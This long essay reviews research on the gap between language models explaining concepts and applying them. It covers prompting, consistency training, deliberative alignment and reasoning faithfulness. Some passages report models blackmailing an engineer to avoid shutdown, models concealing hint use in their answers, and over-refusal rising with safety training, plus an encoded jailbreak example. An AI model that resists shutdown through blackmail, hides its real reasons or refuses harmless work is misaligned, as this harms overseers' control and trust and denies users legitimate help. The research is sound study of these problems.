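In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (April 2026) compared giving models facts with giving them procedures. For each problem in competition mathematics, graduate science and programming, GPT-5.2 wrote one short paragraph of facts, such as definitions and theorems, and another describing a general strategy. Neither paragraph was supposed to contain the answer or any intermediate results. Six open models then tried the problems with and without this help.

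Facts raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 percentage points across models and subjects, and procedures raised it by 9.4. Procedures did better in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, sometimes by only a tenth of a point. The instructions also gave procedures a slight advantage, because Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write the procedure as a hint for solving the problem but not to say how the facts were connected to the question.

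GPT-5.2 is also much stronger than the models it was helping, and picking out the relevant theorem or strategy can be a large part of solving a problem. The experiment shows that weaker models can use a good explanation in the prompt, but not that they would gain as much from one they wrote themselves. QwQ-32B, the largest reasoning model of the six, gained only 1.9 points from facts and 2.8 from procedures.

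Wu and colleagues also built a collection of 32 million short procedures, extracted from solutions that another model had written. Before solving a problem, a model writes a more general version of the subproblem it faces, much as in step-back prompting, and a program looks up procedures for similar subproblems. Average accuracy for three reasoning models on six benchmarks rose from 50.0% to 58.0%. Part of this gain came from keeping only the answers with shorter reasoning, which gave 53.3% without any procedures. The procedures account for the remaining 4.7 points.

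The choice of procedure matters a great deal. When the advice was retrieved instead from two small collections of general problem-solving templates, Qwen3-32B's average fell from 63.4% to about 55%. A model given a sound procedure that doesn't suit the problem can do worse than it would with no procedure.

A model can also apply written principles after it has drafted an answer. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) puts a set of principles in the prompt, has the model evaluate its draft against them, and then has it criticise and revise the draft. The paper reports that answers then follow the principles significantly better, without any training. The method resembles the rhyme checklist, except that the model has a draft to correct, which helps if it judges better than it writes.

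### Handing the procedure to an interpreter

For some procedures, the model can write a program and let an interpreter run it instead of carrying out the steps itself. A one-line program would have avoided GPT-4o's mistakes with five-digit multiplication. Similarly, the models that wrote programs for Lawsen didn't have to list thousands of moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier method, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and an interpreter runs it. This gives an unusually strong guarantee that the written steps produce the answer, because the interpreter only follows the program. The method closes the gap between explaining and applying for the user, but the model still can't carry out the procedure itself.

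An interpreter runs a program's steps reliably, but the steps may still be wrong. On the new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made, nearly half of the programs that worked on a puzzle's own examples failed a fuller test.

The method also works only for concepts that can be expressed in code. A program could check for slant rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary, but it is hard to see how one would detect naive cynicism in a Reddit post. Young makes the same point about open-ended reasoning more generally.

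### Training a model to agree with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) trained a model to avoid such contradictions. They call a model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it judges one.

A model that approved every answer would never contradict itself, so on some tasks the researchers randomly asked for either a correct or an incorrect answer. The model then had to approve the answers it had given as correct and reject those it had given as incorrect. The incoherence test of Mancoridis and colleagues uses the same idea. On the other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from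 guessing.

For training, Li and colleagues had the open model Alpaca-30B produce answers and verdicts, discarded the inconsistent pairs, and trained it on the rest to maximise

log p(answer | question) + log p(verdict | question, answer)

They then repeated the process with the improved model's output. No one had to supply correct answers. Over three rounds, consistency rose from 65% to 94%. The paper's abstract gives a starting figure of 60%, which comes from tests without chain-of-thought prompting on the two arithmetic tasks.

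Agreement between two answers is some evidence that both are right, and accuracy did improve. Averaged over the six tasks, the generator's score rose from 64% to 74% and the validator's from 80% to 88%. But the generator's score fell in the third round, from 77% to 74%, while consistency was still rising.

One task shows how this could happen. The model had to change one number in an equation to reach a new total. For example, it could turn 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 into an equation that equals 52 by changing the 4 to a 1. After three rounds, it found a correct change 47.5% of the time, but its consistency was 97%. If it had judged its own answers as accurately as the validator test suggests, it would have rejected most of its failed attempts, and its consistency would have been about 72%. It may have learned to approve its own mistakes, unless the researchers measured the scores under different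 conditions.

### Allowing for rare answers in FLORA

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter target. Across a whole set of possible answers, the ones a model is more likely to write should also be the ones it is more likely to approve. Training on rankings narrowed the gap between writing and approving answers by 31.8% on average.

However, a model may have good reason not to write an answer that it would approve. Asked for a noble gas, it will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this in a method called FLORA. For a given answer, let

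- **V** be the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct,
- **G** be the probability that it gives the answer when asked for a correct one, and
- **W** be the probability that it gives the answer when asked for an incorrect one.

A consistent model offers an answer as correct only when it believes the answer is correct. So G = V × a, where a is how likely the model is to choose this answer when it believes it. In the same way, W = (1 − V) × b, where b is how likely the model is to choose the answer as a wrong one when it disbelieves it. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

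V ÷ (1 − V) = (G ÷ W) × (b ÷ a)

Both a and b depend largely on how common the answer is, so FLORA treats b ÷ a as 1 and uses the score s = log G − log W. This assumption is stronger than necessary. Training only compares answers to the same question, so b ÷ a only has to be similar across those answers.

With invented probabilities for the question about noble gases:

| Answer | G | W | G ÷ W |
|---|---|---|---|
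| Helium | 0.4 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Oganesson | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 100 |
| Hydrogen (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

By G alone, hydrogen beats oganesson. The corrected score puts the two noble gases level and hydrogen far below them.

FLORA takes pairs of answers in which the validator clearly prefers one, and trains the generator to minimise

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(other)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

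This loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Further terms train the model on answers whose correctness is known. A second version of the method replaces W with the probability of the answer when no question is given.

In the tests on following instructions, the raw score of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time. Correcting the score for answer frequency raised this to around 80% without any training, and training then raised it to 85%. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from scoring the generator in a way that penalised rare answers. Training had a larger effect on the correlation between the corrected score and the validator, which rose from 0.36 to 0.63.

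The two versions of FLORA also performed very differently. The better one ranked answers best in four of six combinations of model and task and tied for best in a fifth. But the version that uses W lowered Gemma 2's score on the instruction task from 78% before training to 61%. Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed sets of answers, so they don't show that a trained model's own first answer improves.

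### Changing the rule or changing the conduct

Generating and judging are both forms of application, so these methods don't change the model's definitions and rules. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains on the explanation as well. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B stated that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but when asked in a separate query to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, it did.

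One method samples a model's stated rule and its response separately, scores how well they match, and uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training can change the rule to fit the behaviour ("explanation training"), the behaviour to fit the rule ("behaviour training"), or both.

Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training on imaginary coins. A model learned to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, but was never told that chance for half of them. It could imitate the flips of these coins without being able to state their chances of heads, much as people could sort Reber's letter strings without stating the rules. The researchers then rewarded the model for naming a probability that fitted its own flips. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for naming the average every time. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65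 on the 40 coins used in this training, and from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins left out of it.

For requests like the one about non-Western thinkers, copies of the model with different ethical outlooks judged whether each response fitted the stated rule. To test the result, Pres and colleagues had another model read the rule and write requests that it predicted Llama would refuse. Llama originally refused 36% of them, and explanation training raised this to 92%. The training makes Llama more predictable, but it could also succeed by making Llama state that it will do something harmful.

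Behaviour training affected conduct more. The success rate of attempts to get harmful output fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. It is less clear that the stated rule caused the improvement. A comparison model, trained by rewarding good responses without showing the judge any rule, did slightly better on the test with newly written requests.

Without safeguards, models also tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for everything. Nearly any response can be said to fit that rule, so the measured gap closes even though almost nothing about the model's behavior can be predicted from the rule. Pres and colleagues countered this by requiring each rule to specify what the model would and would not write. They also found that the training data must include requests a model would refuse, because otherwise a vague rule scores as well as a precise one.

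### Training with the rules in the prompt, then removing them

Deliberative alignment teaches a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have a model write chains of thought that refer to them, followed by answers.
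3. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains. To reproduce the reasoning, it now has to supply the rules from memory.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model that can see the rules.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model being trained had to infer the rules from examples. In OpenAI's illustration of the new method, someone sends o1 an encoded request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

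OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting such tricks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the rules.

Smaller models can learn to write this kind of reasoning without reliably acting on it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning from larger models to train six small models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The small models still gave some unsafe answers, often with reasoning included. For many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe.

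When the trained model gave unsafe answers, its internal state was also closer to that of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore selected, from eight answers, the one with the internal state least similar to the earlier model's. This cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores fell by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on a broad knowledge test. The result suggests that tendencies from before safety training persist despite the new reasoning, though similarity alone doesn't prove that they caused the unsafe answers.

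### Demonstrations with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reasons as well as actions helps. They used fictional situations in which a model has an incentive to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time, and still did so 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to act unethically despite a similar incentive.

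The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, which they removed before training. The assistant still resisted, but it usually also discussed its values and why the act would be wrong. Training on the best set of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The size of the training sets doesn't explain the difference, which was similar when each set had exactly 8,000 examples. The contrast is striking because the assistant always did the right thing in both sets, though the new responses may have been better in other ways too.

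A smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised users on their ethical dilemmas and faced no temptation itself, worked at least as well. In the last step of making these examples, Claude rewrote each answer with reference to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the trained model gave in to temptation 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct than models trained on temptations similar to those in the test.

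Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed it. But the models were trained on different amounts of this material, and more training could have improved recall and behavior separately.

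*Beyond Preferences* (2026), a partial counterexample, compares a constitution based on people's stated reasons and values with one from an earlier method. Models trained on the two did about equally well on benchmarks, although the first put more emphasis on ethics and safety. However, both models learned from written principles, so the comparison tests the effect of where the principles come from rather than whether explaining them helps.

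Written reasons can also lead a model to act wrongly. Before blackmailing the engineer, one model wrote that this "could be considered blackmail". It had recognised the relevant concept, but it acted on the bad principle that its "primary directive" was to serve American interests, which a shutdown would prevent.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

Methods that rely on written reasoning work best if the reasoning determines the answer. A model might instead use spelling to conclude that "cough" and "bough" rhyme, then fill in the checklist to match.

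Young measured how often models disclose that a hint influenced their answers. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it had relied on the hint.

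Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They most often acknowledged hints about cheating, such as an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key (79%). They acknowledged hints involving a professor (54%) or their own supposed earlier answer (36%) much less often.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97% instead of 54% for hints from the professor. A model can easily mention a professor, offer some other argument, and still give the professor's answer. Some models may also have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, and so had nothing to acknowledge.

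Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may just leave out most of the reasoning.

Changing the written steps is a more direct way to find out whether they matter. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks. The same could be done with the rhyme checklist, by altering the entry for "bough" so that it ends in an f. A model that was using the checklist would then call the pair a slant rhyme, while one whose answer was already fixed would give the same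 answer as before.

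## Competing accounts of why the gaps arise

GPT-4o ended the first line of its ABAB poem with "out" and the third line, which should have rhymed with it, with "soft". A written checklist would probably have prevented the mistake if the model had no room to compare sounds before choosing a word, but it would help much less if the model's knowledge of the rule has no influence on what it writes. The remedy therefore depends on the cause, for which there are at least five competing accounts.

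### Explanation and execution as separate patterns

Zhang argues that models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out as two skills with nothing to connect them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model represents each word or number by a kind of average over all its uses. When Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat the words "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day" and "tragedy". For "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal".
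2. The network cannot calculate exactly. Given 43 × 78, its attention mechanism can only average what is already in the prompt, so other layers have to supply the answer, 3,354. Those layers compute functions made of straight-line pieces, which cannot multiply exactly, so training fills them with memorised results.
3. Training to predict the next word treats an explanation of multiplication and a problem such as 23 × 17 as unrelated pieces of text. The explanation therefore never comes to guide the calculation.

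The first step rests on weak evidence, because "9.11 is a" does not indicate that the topic is arithmetic, and "day" is a sensible continuation. The second overstates the precision a model needs, since any estimate within half a unit of 3,354 rounds to the right whole number. Zhang also claims that circuits of fixed depth cannot perform multiplication, but multiplying two whole numbers is a standard example of what the relevant class of circuits can do.

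Direct evidence of a general procedure also comes from a study of Llama-3.1-8B by Feucht and colleagues, which the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann describe in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. The model used the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes eight months after June. It turned June into 6, added 8 and converted 14 into February.

The third step matters most for the gap. Textbooks often print a rule just above a worked example, and a model that uses the rule will predict the example better. Next-word training should therefore reward some connection between rules and their examples.

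Separate mechanisms would not be enough to produce a gap. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reports that the brain's language areas do not respond when people do arithmetic, and that some people who have lost nearly all language can still calculate and play chess. Yet most people can use the rules of arithmetic they state. Zhang's maps of LLaMA2 are at best evidence that the mechanisms are separate, and the theory also requires that the connection between them be missing.

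If Zhang is right, the gap should persist in larger models, and the internal separation should persist in reasoning models. Zhang's analysis covers only models without tools or reasoning scaffolding, so improvements from written steps do not directly refute it.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli, as well as Sinha and colleagues, think models often have the rule but make mistakes when carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues point out that models in the Tower of Hanoi study followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, which would be odd if they did not have the plan. If this account is right, accuracy should be nearly perfect on short items and decline smoothly as tasks get longer.

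Raju and Netrapalli also suggest why models do well on short tasks. At each step the model turns its internal state into a definite token. If the state is slightly off, the nearest token is usually still the right one, and the error disappears, much as rounding 6.98 to 7 removes an error before the next calculation.

The two groups disagree about why errors increase. In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy on a given task and prompt depends only on length, but Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the history lowered later accuracy even when the history stayed the same length.

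Raju and Netrapalli restrict their formula to repetitive tasks with one right answer and few possible tokens at each step, so it isn't meant to cover rhymes.

### No room to compute in a direct answer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do before producing each token. Writing intermediate steps gives it more passes through the network and lets it build on earlier results. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that a wrong answer given without intermediate steps is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

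Their best illustration is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It was given a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what was too big. The model preferred "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more. It had received no new information, so the extra computation alone made the difference.

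If this account is right, having the model write out its steps should close the gap. A model that writes out the steps, gets the information it needs and still acts against that information would be a counterexample.

### Common definitions and rare instances

Training text may contain many copies of a definition but few worked examples. Zhang cites Dziri and colleagues, who found that models solved multi-step problems mainly when parts of the computation had appeared often in training. If frequency causes the gap, models should do better on familiar examples than on unfamiliar ones of the same length and difficulty.

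The letter-counting test comes close to checking this. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 usually counted correctly in "raspberry" but never in "waspbewwy", an invented word made by changing each r in "raspberry" to a w.

Varied wording in the training text may matter as well as frequency. Zhang also describes a study in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2 model on facts about people, with matching questions and answers. The model answered questions like those in its training almost perfectly, but it correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about other people unless the researchers had reworded the training text extensively.

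Nobody seems to have counted how often definitions and instances of the 32 potemkin concepts appear in training data. The training-frequency account looks doubtful for rhyme schemes, because the web probably contains far more ABAB poems than explanations of what ABAB means.

### An easy question and a hard one

The gap may also arise because the test's application task is harder than its explanation task. For example, a mixed-strategy equilibrium can be defined in a sentence, but inventing a game that has a particular one requires algebra. If unequal difficulty is the cause, people who can give the definition should fail the application task about as often as models do, and the gap should reverse when explaining is the harder task.

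The second prediction has some support from Liu and colleagues, whose models applied a hidden rule better than they stated it.

The first prediction remains largely untested, and testing it fairly requires care. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better.

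*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a related bias called "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an exaggerated view of human abilities. The claim that no human would give a potemkin pattern of answers may reflect this bias, as the results from physics students suggest.

### Checking the predictions

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each account explains eight of the cases.

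| Case | Separate patterns | Small errors | No room | Rare instances | Unequal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes a bad rhyme, then rejects it | Well | Badly | Partly | Badly | Badly |
| Models call 9.11 larger than 9.9 | Well | Badly | Partly | Well | Badly |
| A supplied method fixes Claude's five-digit multiplication | Badly | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Tower of Hanoi solutions collapse at about eight disks | Partly | Well | Badly | Partly | Partly |
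| GPT-5.4 miscounts "waspbewwy" until it can reason | Badly | Badly | Well | Well | Badly |
| Gemma gives untried buttons infinite value, then presses green | Well | Badly | Badly | Partly | Badly |
| Models use a hidden rule better than they state it | Partly | Badly | Badly | Badly | Well |
| Models write a correct program for a new grid puzzle, then misjudge examples | Well | Badly | Partly | Badly | Badly |

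Accumulating errors explain the long tasks and little else. Choosing one rhyme or comparing two decimals gives errors no time to build up.

Lack of room to work through a problem explains why written steps help so much with counting and multiplication, but not why reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with plenty of tokens left. Gemma's failure to choose an untried button is even harder to explain this way, because the model had already written down everything it needed to choose one.

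Zhang's account explains the short failures well, but it has the most trouble explaining successes, such as Claude's five-digit multiplication once the prompt contained the method.

The rarity of an instance cannot explain why a model performs differently on two tasks about the same new grid puzzle, since both tasks were equally unfamiliar. Unequal difficulty doesn't explain the difference well either, because writing a working program is presumably at least as hard as judging whether a pair of grids follows the rule. Few people who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme would probably rhyme "out" with "soft", though nobody has tested this.

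A sixth possibility, interference, may explain the short failures better than any of these. A model may contain a mechanism that gives the right answer and others that outweigh it. For example, the ordering used for software versions could outweigh the ordering used for decimals, and the model may have chosen "soft" because it fit the meaning of the line so well. Unlike Zhang's account, this one allows the rule to influence execution, but too weakly to produce the right answer.

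The interference account can also be tested, because if it is correct, strengthening the right mechanism should fix the error without further training or written steps. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of bracket matching by Rai and colleagues in which this raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. But in the medical experiment by Basu and colleagues, strengthening features associated with hazards changed nothing. Outside researchers cannot run this test on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released the network.

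### Competence and performance

If interference or lack of room causes a failure, the model may still understand the concept. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction between competence and performance in 1965. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should distinguish competence from performance in machines, as they do in humans. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about gravity. They drop their toys as though they didn't because their motor control is poor.

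The danger is that this can excuse any failure, since one can always claim that something got in the way of the model's competence. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees cannot speak, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim. He learned some words but not the grammar, which made a real lack of competence more likely. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes a similar rule, that one may credit a model with a capacity after a failure only if something else explains the failure better than the lack of that capacity. The distinction applies to successes too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a high score does not establish competence if the model could have used a shortcut.

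By this standard, GPT-5.4 can count letters, because its errors disappeared when it could write out the steps. The case for Gemma is weaker, because it still avoided the untried buttons when given clearer instructions.

It can be hard to tell whether a researcher has removed an obstacle or supplied the missing ability. A prompt containing the method for long multiplication might do either. In Zhang's experiment, the prompt probably removed an obstacle, because the models could already write suitable instructions for five-digit problems. A checklist written by an expert, however, could easily teach a model something new.

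### Understanding as an ability

Ryle held that a chess player who recites every maxim but still plays stupidly does not know how to play. The philosopher Alison Hills holds a related view about understanding why something is true. Queloz and Beckmann summarise such understanding, on her view, as a cluster of abilities that express mastery of the relation between a fact and the reasons for it. Explaining can be one of these abilities, but a model that can only explain does not have this kind of understanding.

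The most serious difficulty is that a model can succeed by using the wrong information. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. Swapping the name often reversed the classification.

A defender of the ability view can reply that the model could only ever judge reviews with helpful names in them. I think this reply is right, but it makes the view much harder to apply, because we then have to decide which new cases a model must handle. Even if a model has answered many cases correctly, it may not have been tested on the one that would expose the shortcut.

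Anyone who says that understanding is a cluster of abilities must also say how many of them are enough. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could explain the scheme and detect the error, which is more than reciting a maxim, but it could not write the line.

### Understanding in degrees and parts

Queloz and Beckmann think a model's abilities may depend on different internal mechanisms, some sound and some not, so it could understand a subject for one task but not for another. They also distinguish the depth of its understanding, meaning how accurate and general the mechanisms are, from its "hold", meaning how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does.

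Their example is a small model that predicts the turns of Manhattan taxis, which Vafa, a co-author of the potemkin paper, trained with colleagues. The turns it predicted were nearly always legal, but together they implied streets that could not exist, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered a faithful map from the model's internal activity. The errors came from a mechanism that marked the taxi's position too weakly when the destination was unusually far away or the route included forced detours.

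A map the taxi cannot use is arguably not worth much to a passenger. Queloz and Beckmann can agree, because on their view deep understanding with a weak hold does not justify trust. The distinction still matters for repairing the model, because a model that lacks a map needs different training from one that uses its map badly.

The harder objection is that the evidence is limited. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that without looking inside GPT-4o, nobody can say whether it lacked a sound mechanism for writing rhymes, had one but failed to use it, or overrode it. Most of the detailed evidence they cite comes from fairly small models. The view therefore explains what it would mean to say that a model understands a concept, but doesn't establish whether many of the systems people use do.

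They also have to explain why people should get simpler treatment when human brains contain many mechanisms too. They answer that human abilities occur together reliably enough for one to be evidence of the others. This is true up to a point, but the example of the physics students weakens the argument.

### Whether the model lacks the concept

Mancoridis and colleagues draw the most negative conclusion. They call a model's understanding potemkin if the model makes even one error after passing a keystone test.

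This standard treats people and models differently. People who understand haikus sometimes miscount syllables, but the framework describes people by their settled interpretations, which exclude such slips. The benchmark counts every wrong answer that follows a correct definition against the model. Millière and Rathkopf complain more generally that researchers readily accept that people may know more than they show, but usually distinguish knowledge from performance in models only to discount the models' successes.

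Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, which would be a lot of slips, and that a competent person would rarely make some of those mistakes. This reply is convincing for rhymes and triangles, but less so for Reddit posts on which experts might disagree.

A second problem is that the framework treats a model's interpretation as a function, which must always give the same string the same label. GPT-4o offered a line as a valid continuation of the poem and then judged that the line's last word did not rhyme, so it seems to have labelled the same string both valid and invalid. The incoherence results suggest that such contradictions are not rare, so some models may have no single interpretation to call right or wrong.

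The obvious fix is to assume that a model has separate functions for judging and writing. GPT-4o's judging function could then be correct for ABAB while its writing function is incorrect. But that would mean the model understood the concept when judging and not when writing, which is very close to what Queloz and Beckmann say.
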